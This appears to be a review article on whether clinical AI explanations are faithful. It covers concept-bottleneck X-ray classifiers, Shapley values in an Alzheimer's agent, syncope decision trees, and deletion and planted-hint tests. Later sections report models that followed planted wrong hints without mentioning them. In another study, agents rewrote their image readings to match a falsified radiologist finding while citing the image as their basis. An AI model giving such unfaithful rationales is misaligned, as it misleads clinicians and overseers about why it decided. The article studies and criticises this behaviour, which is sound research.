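Chen and colleagues also tested whether the retrieved passages influenced the agents' answers, by replacing them with passages for unrelated questions. MedAgent-R1's accuracy fell by about 17 points, from 75.1% to 58.5%. The agent trained only on correct answers lost about 5 points, from 74.6% to 69.4%, so it had made little use of the passages. The starting figures are identical to the averages on the full exam sets, so the accuracies before and after the replacement may come from different sets of questions, but that would affect both agents.

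Even MedAgent-R1 got more than half of the questions right when given useless evidence, so it could have answered many questions without the sources it cited. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their training can require the evidence to support the answer but not to influence it, because the reward never depends on whether the evidence affected the decision. Other studies have run similar tests on the reasons models state rather than the sources they cite.

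A model that relies on the evidence it is given can also repeat errors in that evidence. Ahmed and colleagues inserted 15 false statements into the facts that HEG-TKG gave to GPT-4.1. The model gave the correct answer in 12 cases, mixed true and false in one, and repeated the false statement in two, both about treatment. In one of those two, it wrote that corticosteroids are harmful in Duchenne muscular dystrophy, when they are standard care.

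Ahmed and colleagues rightly count the 12 correct answers as a success for safety. They attribute them to the model's prior knowledge, although the true facts retrieved alongside the false one may also have helped. If they are right, those answers came at least partly from the model's memory, and the displayed facts did not decide them. Ahmed and colleagues add that a clinician could have traced all 15 false statements through their citations. For the claim about corticosteroids, the clinician would have had to open the cited article and notice that the claim isn't there. A specialist surprised by the claim might do that, but a general practitioner with no reason to doubt it probably wouldn't.

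## Can these systems show which patient data mattered?

When DeepRare missed a rare disease, the most common reason was that it had given the wrong weight to the patient's signs and symptoms. Checking the citations doesn't reveal this kind of error. A few systems try to show the weights by adding a conventional predictive model. Because this model calculates its answer from a fixed list of inputs, researchers can work out how much each input contributed.

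### From an X-ray to named findings

CBM-RAG, which classifies chest X-rays as pneumonia, COVID-19 or normal, uses a concept bottleneck model. *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (2025) describes this as two models in sequence. The first takes an image and predicts which concepts on a preset list are present. The second predicts the diagnosis from those concepts. If *x* is the image, *g* the first model and *f* the second, the prediction is

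*ŷ* = *f*(*g*(*x*))

The bottleneck is that *f* never receives the image. If the list has no entry for fluid around the lungs, *f* cannot directly take it into account.

Alam, Srivastav and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpretable Radiology Report Generation via Concept Bottlenecks using a Multi-Agentic RAG*, explain how CBM-RAG gets its concepts and scores. GPT-4 generated 20 medical descriptors for each category. An image model called CheXagent converts each part of the X-ray into a list of numbers, and a separate text model does the same for each descriptor. A program measures how similar the descriptor is to each part of the image, keeps the highest similarity as the descriptor's score, and rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1. If *sⱼ* is the score of concept *j* and *w*(*c*, *j*) is the weight that training has given it for class *c*, the total for that class is

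*z*(*c*) = *w*(*c*, 1)·*s*₁ + *w*(*c*, 2)·*s*₂ + ⋯ + *w*(*c*, *n*)·*sₙ*

Each concept's contribution is its weight times its score. Here is an invented example for the class "pneumonia":

| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or pus) | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Clear lungs | 0.2 | −3.0 | −0.6 |
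| Total for pneumonia | | | 1.7 |

In the 2025 demonstration by Alam and colleagues, users see the concepts ranked by the size of their contributions and can open a heatmap showing where each one matched the image. They can also edit the scores. A radiologist who sees no consolidation can lower its score from 0.9 to 0.1, which cuts its contribution to 0.2 and the total for pneumonia to 0.1. Another class may then have a higher total. The radiologist can thus change one finding and see how the diagnosis responds, which a transcript of agents talking does not allow.

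The class with the highest total wins, so a reader has to subtract one column of contributions from the other to see what decided between two diagnoses. If consolidation adds 1.8 to pneumonia and 2.3 to COVID-19, it favours COVID-19 by 0.5, even though 1.8 is the largest number in the pneumonia column.

### Does "consolidation" mean consolidation?

The contributions add up to the class total, so they are a faithful account of the second stage. Alam and colleagues tested this by removing concepts from the calculation, and performance fell sharply when they removed the largest contributions first. That result was almost guaranteed, because removing the largest terms from a sum usually changes it most. Performance also improved significantly when they corrected three or four concepts in misclassified X-rays, but the paper doesn't explain where the correct values came from.

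It is much less clear that the "consolidation" score measures consolidation. Comparing an image's numbers with a word's numbers is meaningful only if the models that produced them were trained to give matching images and words similar numbers. CBM-RAG takes its image numbers from one model and its word numbers from another, and the paper describes no step that aligns them.

The classifier could work well even if its concept scores had the wrong names, because each score summarizes the image and training finds whatever weights give the best predictions. CBM-RAG classified 81% of the X-rays correctly, compared with 78% for the best alternatives, but its accuracy would be the same if someone shuffled the concept names. A better test of the names would be to have radiologists mark the concepts on a few hundred X-rays and compare their marks with the scores.

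The scores also aren't probabilities. If the program rescales each X-ray separately, as the description suggests, some concept gets a score of 1 even when the chest is healthy.

CBM-RAG's approach is common because the alternative takes a lot of expert work. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) notes that few large datasets include correct labels for each concept, so many developers rely on concepts that software generates or discovers. *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* compromises by using expert input and extracting phrases that indicate disease from the radiology reports accompanying the X-rays, so those labels at least come from what a radiologist wrote about that patient.

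### A second set of scores for the report

After CBM-RAG classifies the X-ray, its agents write a report that is less closely tied to each concept's contribution to the classification. In the 2024 paper, the radiologist agent consults the retrieved documents and calculates a new "influence" score for each concept, based on its relevance and diagnostic significance. The writer agent then composes the report from these scores. The report could therefore give more space to a finding that medical documents discuss at length, even if another finding, such as consolidation, decided the classification. Alam and colleagues don't report how well the influence scores agree with the original contributions.

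Five language models, rather than radiologists, graded the reports in that study by comparing them with reference reports generated by another model. The multi-agent reports averaged between 0.84 and 0.90 on five measures, and single-agent reports averaged between 0.80 and 0.84. However, one of the graders, Llama 3.1, scored reports from GPT-4 alone at least as high as the multi-agent reports on every measure.

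Alam and colleagues also measured how clearly the reports for the three categories differed. The multi-agent reports did worst on all four statistics. The researchers attribute this to real overlap between COVID-19 and pneumonia. That is possible, but vaguer reports would produce the same result.

### How Shapley values divide a prediction

ADAM-1 looks for signs of Alzheimer's disease in gut bacteria and clinical records. In *ADAM*, Huang, Sekhon and colleagues (2025) used 335 stool samples from about 100 nursing-home residents in Massachusetts, together with details such as age, frailty and medication. About a third of the samples came from people with Alzheimer's.

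One agent runs XGBoost, a conventional program that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. A decision tree is a series of questions about the data, such as whether the patient is over 80, that ends in a prediction. One small tree is easy to read, but hundreds of them added together are not. The agent therefore also calculates Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features that went into it. For feature *i*, the value is

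φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where *n* is the number of features, *v*(*S*) is the model's prediction when it has only the features in *S*, and the sum covers every set *S* that leaves out *i*. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when feature *i* joins the set. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. A Shapley value is thus the average change that a feature makes, over every order in which the features could arrive.

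Suppose a model has only two features, a patient's age and the presence of a certain bacterium. It predicts a risk of 0.20 with neither, 0.30 with age alone, 0.40 with the bacterium alone and 0.70 with both. There are two possible orders:

| Order | Age adds | Bacterium adds |
|---|---|---|
| Age first | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 | 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 |
| Bacterium first | 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30 | 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 |
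| Average (Shapley value) | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The two values add up to 0.50, the full rise from 0.20 to 0.70. On their own, age and the bacterium would add only 0.10 and 0.20. The other 0.20 appears only when the model has both, and the formula splits it equally between them. This equal split is a convention, and nothing in the data shows that half of the joint effect belongs to age.

A Shapley value also shows how much a feature contributed to the model's prediction, not whether it causes the disease. If the bacterium is common in frail people, and frail people more often have Alzheimer's, the model may use it as a sign of frailty. The bacterium would then get a large value even if it did no harm to the brain.

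### The values explain a different model

In ADAM-1, an agent running on GPT-4o-mini decides whether a sample comes from someone with Alzheimer's. It bases the decision on an XGBoost model's prediction and Shapley values, earlier laboratory data and passages from a library of 76,751 publications. It also uses a summary written by a second agent, which runs on GPT-4o and receives the same prediction and Shapley values. The Shapley values therefore describe the XGBoost model, not the agent that makes the decision.

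The feature values measure how much each feature moved XGBoost's prediction. They may also affect GPT-4o-mini's decision, because it receives them and its instructions include a step for considering them, but they don't measure how much each feature mattered to that decision. GPT-4o-mini could give no weight to the feature with the largest value, or reverse the verdict because of an article. Its instructions also include steps for adjusting the decision threshold and handling likely misclassifications.

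The results show that GPT-4o-mini and XGBoost sometimes disagree. Over 30 runs with different random splits of the data, ADAM-1 had an average F1 of 0.726 and XGBoost 0.677. The scores would have been identical if GPT-4o-mini had always repeated XGBoost's answer on the same test cases, so ADAM-1's advantage must come from cases where the two models disagreed. In those cases, the Shapley values explain a prediction that the system rejected.

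The advantage is uncertain. Each of the 30 runs tested ADAM-1 on only 30 samples, and all the runs drew on the same hundred or so residents. The runs are therefore not independent, and the reported *p*-value of 0.04 is probably too low. Half of the test samples came from people with Alzheimer's, compared with a third of the whole collection, and a higher share tends to raise F1.

One of the published reports shows how confusing the mixture can be. It concerns an 81-year-old man whom ADAM-1 classified as not having Alzheimer's, with a probability of 24.2%. The report lists the top Shapley values:

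| Feature | Shapley value |
|---|---|
| *Neglecta timonensis*, a gut bacterium | +0.7978 |
| Seizure medication | +0.7696 |
| *Faecalibacterium prausnitzii*, another gut bacterium | −0.6193 |

Together these values add up to +0.95, a push towards Alzheimer's, although the system's answer is that the patient doesn't have it. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because XGBoost starts from a baseline and features not on the list may have pulled the prediction down. The report's text suggests some candidates, including the absence of high blood pressure and a balanced mix of bacteria, but doesn't give their Shapley values. A physician therefore couldn't tell how much each of them contributed to the negative answer.

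The report adds that the negative value for *F. prausnitzii* indicates a protective effect. Huang and colleagues similarly conclude from their two sample reports that a balanced microbiome may protect against the disease. The Shapley values can't support either conclusion, because they show only that the bacterium led XGBoost to lower its prediction. A bacterium that merely thrives in healthier people would have the same effect on the model.

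### Explaining the system as a whole

ADAM-1 also uses Shapley values for its global explanation. Global explanations usually average each feature's Shapley values across patients, and the result depends on whether the average keeps their signs. If a bacterium adds 0.3 to the prediction for half of the patients and subtracts 0.3 for the other half, its plain average is zero and it looks irrelevant. Averaging the sizes without their signs gives 0.3, which shows that the bacterium matters but not that it works in both directions. *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment* notes more generally that global explanations might overlook the subtleties of individual cases. ADAM-1's summary comes from XGBoost, so a hospital committee that relied on it would learn how that companion model behaves.

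EMAI offers a global explanation in words. *Experience-guided multi-agent interpretable framework for radiology report summarization* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents the system, which is designed to condense a radiologist's detailed findings into a short conclusion. According to Collaco and colleagues, it groups past reports into clusters and derives general "experience" rules from them. For a new report, a manager agent oversees four others: one retrieves relevant rules, one finds similar reports, one analyses the findings and one writes the conclusion. An invented example of a rule might be that a conclusion should mention a lung nodule and enlarged lymph nodes together, because the combination suggests cancer.

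A reader can understand and dispute such a rule, which is an advantage over a ranking of bacteria. But there is little evidence that the rules work as explanations. Collaco and colleagues report improved summaries, clinician trust and error detection among EMAI's results, but they don't say how many clinicians took part, what the clinicians rated or what the comparison was. They also describe no separate test of the rules.

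Such a test would have two parts, because a rule could accurately summarize what radiologists did in past reports but poorly predict what EMAI will do. Suppose the rule about nodules and lymph nodes holds in 90 of 100 past reports where it applies, but the writing agent follows it in only 60 of 100 new ones. To measure how often the agent follows the rule, the developers would have to run the system on new reports. They could also delete the rule to see whether the conclusions change.

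Physicians have objected to rule-based explanations in another setting. *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* describes a session in which physicians tried several ways of explaining a tool that recommends ventilator settings. They unanimously wanted to drop the rule-based version. The rules only approximated the model, and the physicians feared that inexperienced colleagues would mistake them for validated medicine. Two of them wrote of "false security". EMAI's rules differ in that its agents use them to do the work, but the worry about novices still applies, since frequent habits in old reports may include bad ones.

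### Trees for patients who faint

The most recent system uses a conventional model to make its predictions. *An explainable multi-agent system for syncope diagnosis and prognosis in the emergency department* (Dipaola, Gatti and colleagues, *PLOS Digital Health*, 30 November 2026) studies syncope, a brief loss of consciousness. Most faints are harmless, but some come from heart disease and can precede sudden death. The researchers enrolled 266 consecutive patients at three hospitals, with a typical age of 73. Language models help prepare the data, and decision trees then predict whether the cause is cardiovascular and whether the patient will have an adverse event within 30 days.

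A physician can follow each step of a patient's path through a decision tree. Suppose the tree checks for a history of heart disease, then for an abnormal electrocardiogram, and puts patients with both in the high-risk group. Those two findings are the reason for the prediction, so explaining it doesn't require Shapley values or a companion model.

Dipaola and colleagues report the trees' performance as Matthews correlation coefficients, 0.574 for the cause and 0.434 for the 30-day events. With TP and TN for the numbers of correct positive and negative predictions, and FP and FN for the false ones, the coefficient is

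MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

It is 1 for perfect predictions, about 0 for guessing and −1 for predictions that are always wrong. If half of the patients had a cardiovascular cause and the tree made both kinds of error equally often, a score of 0.574 would mean the tree was right about 79% of the time.

Adverse events are rarer, so the coefficient is more informative than accuracy for predicting them. In a hypothetical group of 200 patients, 26 will have an event. A tree flags 33 patients and is right about 15 of them, so it misses 11 events and raises 18 false alarms. Its accuracy is 85.5%, and its coefficient is 0.43, close to the published result. A program that flagged nobody would be useless but have an accuracy of 87%, and by convention its coefficient would be 0. A coefficient of 0.43 therefore shows some ability to predict events, but this tree misses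 about two in five, so a physician couldn't safely rely on it alone to send people home.

Earlier syncope models give a rough idea of whether readable trees are less accurate. *Validation of syncope short-term outcomes prediction by machine learning models* (Giaj Levra, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 257 patients at six Italian hospitals, and shares several authors with the new study. For 30-day events, the best coefficient in the results table was 0.32 (the abstract gives 0.36), from a model that combines many trees. A language model that read each patient's data as text reached 0.27, which supports the decision to use trees for the predictions.

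*A Hybrid Model for 30-Day Syncope Prognosis Prediction in the Emergency Department* (2023) reached 0.43 by adding hand-picked logical rules to XGBoost, which scored 0.32 alone. The developers looked for the rules in the complete dataset, so the 0.43 may be too high. The studies' scores aren't directly comparable, because they used different patients and Giaj Levra and colleagues excluded those at low risk. Still, the decision trees appear to perform at least in the same range as models that are harder to read.

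To score the trees on the cause of the faint, two investigators decided each patient's true cause by reading the emergency department's reports. If the language models drew on the same reports, a tree could score well by repeating a diagnosis that a physician had already written there, such as "probable cardiac syncope". Such a tree would be much less useful for a patient whom nobody had yet assessed.

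### What happens before and after

In all four systems a reader can inspect one part, but other parts prepare its inputs or use its output.

| System | Part a reader can inspect | What comes before it | What comes after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM-RAG | Weights and concept scores | Image and text models produce the scores | Agents rescore the concepts and write the report |
| ADAM-1 | Shapley values for XGBoost | Laboratory and clinical measurements | GPT-4o-mini decides, using other material too |
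| EMAI | Experience rules | Software derives them from past reports | An agent writes the conclusion |
| Syncope system | Decision trees | Language models help to prepare the data | Software generates a clinical report |

Errors made before the inspectable part of a system can be serious. Suppose a language model reads a patient's notes and fills in the facts for a decision tree, with each fact correct 95% of the time. If a path through the tree depends on four facts and the errors are independent, all four are correct for only 81% of patients. For nearly one patient in five, the tree correctly applies its rules to at least one false fact. If an agent dropped the asthma from the record of the woman with palpitations, a weight on "no asthma" would correctly show that the absence of asthma favoured adenosine, even though she has asthma.

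Other kinds of models have this problem too. In the study by Giaj Levra and colleagues, 61% of the patients had no result for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, so the researchers filled in estimates. They tried three estimation methods, and the choice did not significantly affect the performance of their best model. But a physician who saw "normal troponin" among the reasons for a prediction would assume that somebody had measured it.

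*CDR-Agent* (2025) selects established clinical decision rules for an emergency patient, such as a rule about when a child with a head injury needs a scan, and runs each one as a short program. Anyone can read these programs, and they always give the same output for the same input. But a program can't detect that the system has chosen the wrong rule or entered the wrong fact.

I think errors after the inspectable part are worse than errors before it, at least when the system shows the inputs. A physician can check four facts on a decision tree against the patient's chart in a minute or so, and a radiologist can check the X-ray for the consolidation that CBM-RAG scored at 0.9. They can catch many misreadings this way, though not the omission of a fact for which the tree has no question. With ADAM-1, a physician could confirm every measurement and every Shapley value and still not know why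 GPT-4o-mini reached its verdict.

*Beyond Single Systems*, a paper on the ethics of multi-agent AI in radiology, argues that methods like these can explain one agent's decision but not how several agents' decisions combine. This is true of ADAM-1's values as currently computed. But Shapley's formula needs only the predictions with and without each input, so researchers could apply it to the model that gives the verdict. *Clinical AI in Radiology* describes a version called TokenSHAP, which gives an importance value to each token (a word or piece of a word) in a language model's input.

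In ADAM-1, GPT-4o-mini receives about 50,000 tokens of input, far too many to test one at a time. The researchers could instead divide the input into four blocks: XGBoost's output, the written summary, the retrieved literature and the earlier laboratory data. Four blocks have 16 combinations, and running each five times to average out the randomness in the model's answers would take 80 runs per patient. The researchers would also need a version of the summary without XGBoost's figures, because the summary repeats them. The results would show how much XGBoost's output affected the verdict, and therefore how much weight a physician should give its Shapley values.

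## Do the stated reasons drive the answers?

Running ADAM-1 with and without parts of its input would show how much each part affected its verdict. Researchers can test a stated reason in much the same way, by deleting it from the case, asking the model again and seeing whether the answer changes. For example, a report might give asthma as the reason for avoiding adenosine. If the agents recommend verapamil just as often after researchers delete the asthma from the record, the asthma probably didn't determine their choice.

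The test needs no access to the inside of a model, so it also works on commercial systems.

### Five reasons for one newborn

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, used 150 questions from MedQA, the licensing-exam questions that ArgMed-Agents also answered. They tested six models: GPT-4o-mini, GLM-4.7-Flash, MiniMax-M2.5, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and two models trained for medicine, MedGemma-27B and OpenBioLLM-8B. Each model chose an answer and listed the main clinical concepts behind it, usually five. The researchers then deleted one concept at a time from the question and asked again. If *C* is the set of cited concepts, *A*(*q*) the answer to the full question and *A*(*q* ∖ *c*) the answer after the deletion of concept *c*, the score is

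CFS = |{*c* ∈ *C* : *A*(*q* ∖ *c*) ≠ *A*(*q*)}| / |*C*|

CFS stands for Causal Faithfulness Score. It is the share of cited concepts whose deletion changes the answer.

In the paper's worked example, a newborn girl has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving her heart. Her mother was exposed to lithium and has a history of alcohol use disorder. The task is to predict what further tests would most likely show. GPT-4o-mini chose low parathyroid hormone, giving suspected DiGeorge syndrome as its reason. This genetic condition can affect the face, the heart and the parathyroid glands.

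| Concept the model cited | Answer after deletion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal facial features | Same | Unused |
| Heart abnormalities | Different | Causal |
| Mother's substance use | Same | Unused |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Different | Causal |
| Underactive parathyroid glands | Different | Causal |

The model scores 3 out of 5 on this case, well above average. Across the six models, only 23.3% of the cited concepts were causal by this test. The six models' separate scores average 25%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Correct answers had a lower mean score (0.212) than incorrect ones (0.398). Bolla and colleagues conclude that a model can reach a correct answer by a shortcut and then justify it in plausible clinical language.

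The newborn's case shows how hard the score is to interpret. The model inferred DiGeorge syndrome and underactive parathyroid glands, but the case as printed in the paper mentions neither, so it is unclear what the researchers deleted. If they deleted nothing, two of the three "causal" verdicts came from asking the same question twice. If they deleted the answer option about parathyroid hormone, the model could not have chosen it again.

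The finding that the facial features did not affect the model's answer is also doubtful. In a separate test, the researchers had the same case reworded three times, and one version changed the answer. As printed, that version replaces the small jaw and cleft palate with "distinct facial features". Either the details of the face did matter, or the model's answer to this question is unstable.

### Asking the same question twice

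A model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. To attribute a changed answer to a deletion, researchers need to know how often the answer changes when nothing is deleted. Bolla and colleagues report no such control for their deletions, but they asked each full question ten times for a separate measure of consistency, which gives a rough idea of how much the answers vary between runs.

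| Model | Repeat answers that differ from the model's usual one | Deletions that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 17% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 8% | 33% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 9% | 13% |
| MedGemma-27B | 4% | 23% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 27% | 28% |

Random variation could account for nearly all of OpenBioLLM's score and about a quarter of DeepSeek-R1's. On average, the random variation is 12% and the score is 25%, so perhaps half of what the test counts as causal is noise. This is only an estimate, because the paper doesn't state how much randomness the researchers allowed when they re-asked the questions after a deletion.

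Noise could also explain the study's finding that models score lower on questions they answer more consistently (a rank correlation of −0.47). If deleting a concept never had any effect, a model would score 0 on a question it answers the same way every time. On a question where it gives its usual answer only six times in ten, each re-asking would have a 40% chance of producing a different answer, so about two of its five concepts would look causal. The model would seem more faithful on the second question, even though none of its stated reasons affected either answer. Models also tend to be less consistent on questions they get wrong, which could explain at least part of the gap between 0.212 and 0.398.

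Deleting a clue can change a model's answer and still reveal little about whether the model's stated reasons drove that answer. If the model rates two diagnoses as almost equally likely, losing almost any clue may switch its answer from one to the other, whether or not its explanation cited that clue.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested a news forecasting model by removing one article at a time from its input, and reran the unchanged input as a control. In 460 cases, the removal shifted the forecast by more than five percentage points. In 107 of these (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it did by chance. This suggests that evidence can influence an answer without a detectable change in the written reasoning, which is the reverse of what Bolla and colleagues were looking for. Because the five-point threshold is fixed, though, some of the 107 forecast shifts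 may also be due to chance.

### When two clues point the same way

Deletion can also miss a reason that mattered. The record of the woman with palpitations mentions both her asthma and her inhaler. If someone deletes only the word "asthma", a model can still infer the disease from the inhaler and avoid adenosine, and deleting only the inhaler leaves the word "asthma" in the record. Neither deletion changes the answer, so both clues score zero, even though deleting them together might switch the recommendation to adenosine. A Shapley value would give each clue half of the credit, because its calculation also includes the case where both are missing.

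Bolla and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest deleting several concepts at once in future work. The same problem could explain another of their results. MiniMax-M2.5 scored 0.035 on the 102 questions that most models got right, compared with 0.382 on the 23 hardest. The researchers suspect that the model took shortcuts on the easy questions, but a question may be easy because four findings point to the same diagnosis. A model can then use all four without depending on any single one.

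Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) make the same point about redundant steps in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, and add that a changed answer doesn't prove an explanation faithful. A deletion test can show that a fact mattered, but not that it mattered in the way the explanation describes. For example, a model may have learned that exam questions about a fast heartbeat and asthma usually have verapamil as the answer. Deleting the asthma would then change its choice, and the report's sentence about narrowed airways would pass the test, even though the drug's effect on the airways played no part in the choice.

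### Same answer, different words

Bolla and colleagues also compared the models with one another. On average, any two models gave the same answer to 81.2% of questions but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. MiniMax-M2.5 and MedGemma agreed on 94% of answers and shared 9.3% of concepts. The researchers warn that two models that give the same answer don't necessarily corroborate each other.

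The overlap is the number of concepts on both lists divided by the number on either. If two models each list five concepts and have one in common, the overlap is 1/9, or 11%. An average of 8.8% means two lists of five typically share less than one concept.

But when the same model answered the same question repeatedly, its own lists overlapped by only 3% to 13%, with an average of about 7%. So the low overlap between models isn't evidence that different models have different reasons. It probably comes from differences in wording. One list might have "congenital dysmorphic features" and another "cleft palate and small jaw", and the paper describes no step for matching concepts that mean the same thing.

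*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) compares reasons by meaning instead. A clinician and an AI judge each decided whether a medical chatbot's answers were complete, and another model, GPT-5 Mini, compared their reasons. When both found an answer incomplete, their reasons matched fully in 24.6% of cases, partly in 45.2% and not at all in 30.2%. In one case, the clinician objected that the chatbot had not warned a pregnant user about weights that could fall on her abdomen, while the AI judge identified a different omission. These figures depend on GPT-5 Mini's judgment and concern a different task, but they suggest that the gap between shared answers and shared reasons is real and much smaller than the gap between 81% and 9%.

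Differences in meaning between rationales might even help warn that an answer is wrong. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) proposes asking a model for eight answers and, when all eight agree, checking whether their rationales do too. The idea is that correct answers rest on the same medical mechanism, while a shared error has no common mechanism behind it, so the model has to make one up for each rationale.

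### Redacted evidence and planted hints

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar deletion test, using 100 MedQA questions, on better-known models: ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, all released in 2025 and since replaced. Each model explained its reasoning in up to five steps and copied the words from the question that supported each step. The researchers replaced those words with "REDACTED" and asked the question again. Only 10% to 12% of the redactions changed the answer.

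Their printed example has the problem of redundant clues. A six-month-old boy has recurrent bacterial infections, silver hair and abnormal white blood cells, which together suggest a rare inherited immune disorder. The redaction removes the infections from the first sentence but leaves his several hospital stays for them in the second. It also leaves the silver hair and the abnormal blood cells.

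Afolabi and colleagues' figures show that redaction harmed more answers than it improved, although they report that it improved answers more often and take this as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. Redaction spoiled 5% of ChatGPT-5's right answers and corrected 31% of its wrong ones, but the model had 92 right answers and only 8 wrong ones. An average redaction therefore spoiled about 4.6 of the 100 answers and corrected about 2.5. Accuracy fell from 92% to 90% for ChatGPT-5, from 89% to 84% for Gemini, and from 86% to 78% for Claude. (The paper's text gives Claude's drop as one point, but the eight points in its results table fit the other figures.) The study reports no control for random changes here either, so some of the corrections may be luck.

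A second test is more convincing because it adds a cause instead of removing one. The researchers ended each question with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as "Hint: the correct answer is B".

| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with a wrong hint | Followed the hint | Mentioned using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
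| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

Random variation can't explain a drop of 65 to 74 points, and the researchers know the hint caused it because they added the hint themselves. An explanation that argues for B on medical grounds without mentioning the hint is therefore unfaithful, even if its medical statements are all true. Claude mentioned the hint about half the time, but followed it equally often whether or not it mentioned it. When the hint was correct, none of the models acknowledged it.

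The program that looked for acknowledgments searched for set phrases, so it may have missed subtle acknowledgments. The models had only two to four sentences to explain their answers. Few hospital records include the answer, although a referral letter that reads "probable pneumonia" could have a similar influence.

In a third test, however, the planted cue rarely worked. The researchers showed the models three solved questions in which the right answer was always B, then a question with a different right answer. The models wrongly chose B in only 1% or 2% of cases. Older models had followed such patterns. Newer models may be less prone to this, or the MedQA questions may have been too easy to reveal it.

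### What the physicians could see

For the last part of the study, the three models answered 30 medical questions posted on Reddit. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written each one.

The physicians rated medical accuracy at 4.03 for ChatGPT-5, 3.65 for Claude and 3.49 for Gemini. The scores for completeness differed more (4.19, 3.24 and 2.98), though Claude's answers had a length limit that the paper doesn't mention for the others. The three models scored almost the same for logical consistency, between 4.02 and 4.10. Laypeople found them about equally trustworthy, with scores from 3.83 to 3.98.

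The physicians' scores measure accuracy and plausibility, although Afolabi and colleagues describe them as ratings of faithfulness. A physician who reads an answer can judge only whether it is correct and coherent, not whether a hint decided it. The scores of about 4 for logical consistency went to the same three models whose explanations had mostly left out the hints on the exam questions.

### A false finding from a radiologist

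In hospitals, misleading information is more likely to arrive as a finding from a tool or a colleague. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) tested four agents, each built on a different Claude model, on 20 yes-or-no questions about radiology images in August 2026. Each agent first answered from the image alone and gave a one-sentence rationale. It then received a finding that contradicted the correct answer, and answered again. In one condition, the finding came from an image-analysis tool that the agent could call. In the other, it was a quoted sentence attributed to a radiologist.

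The researchers counted how often an agent gave up an answer that had been correct.

| Model | False finding from the tool | Same finding attributed to a radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

For Opus 5, the strongest model tested, the difference is statistically significant despite the small sample. The tool-results condition also serves as a rough control for noise. Opus 5 changed only one answer there, so simply answering a second time can't explain the ten changes in the other condition.

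Across the models and conditions, when a model abandoned its answer, its rationale almost never noted any conflict with the new finding, and most rationales cited the image as their basis. In one case, Opus 5 first wrote that both halves of the diaphragm had a normal dome shape. After it was given the radiologist's supposed finding, it described the same image as showing "loss of the normal diaphragmatic dome contour". It mentioned that it agreed with the radiologist, but not that it had changed its reading.

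Changing the answer may have been sensible, because Opus 5 was right only 72% of the time on its own and a real radiologist would probably do better. An agent that wrote "I read the image as normal, but I defer to the radiologist" would be faithfully explaining a reasonable decision. Claiming to see the abnormality is worse, because a physician who reads the rationale will think that two observers found it independently.

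The pilot can't show that the word "radiologist" made the difference, as Roy and colleagues acknowledge. The agent always received the radiologist's finding, written as ordinary prose, but it received the tool's finding, formatted as structured data, only if it called the tool. Sonnet 5 didn't call the tool in 7 of its 15 cases, and the study counts these as correct answers kept. In the other eight, it saw the false finding and followed it three times. Opus 5 usually called the tool but seems to have ignored the result. In 16 of 18 cases, it gave the same answer whether the tool was right or wrong, so its good score in the tool condition doesn't mean that it could detect a false finding.

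The evidence about the rationales is weaker than the evidence about the answers. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the models under test, was the only judge of whether each rationale noted a conflict, and nobody checked its labels by hand. The researchers planned to use 251 questions but stopped at 20. All four models come from one company, and their reasoning settings differed.

### Explanations that predict behavior

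These studies look for failures. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether explanations contain anything useful about how a model decides. In their test, a model predicts, for example, whether a patient has heart disease, and explains why. A second model then tries to guess what the first one will predict for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If the guesses are right with probability *p*₀ without the explanation and *p*₁ with it, the gain is

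*G* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₀)

If an explanation raises the share of correct guesses from 72% to 80%, it prevents 8/28 of the wrong guesses, so the gain is about 29%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Three of the seven datasets were medical, covering heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer. Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11% to 37%.

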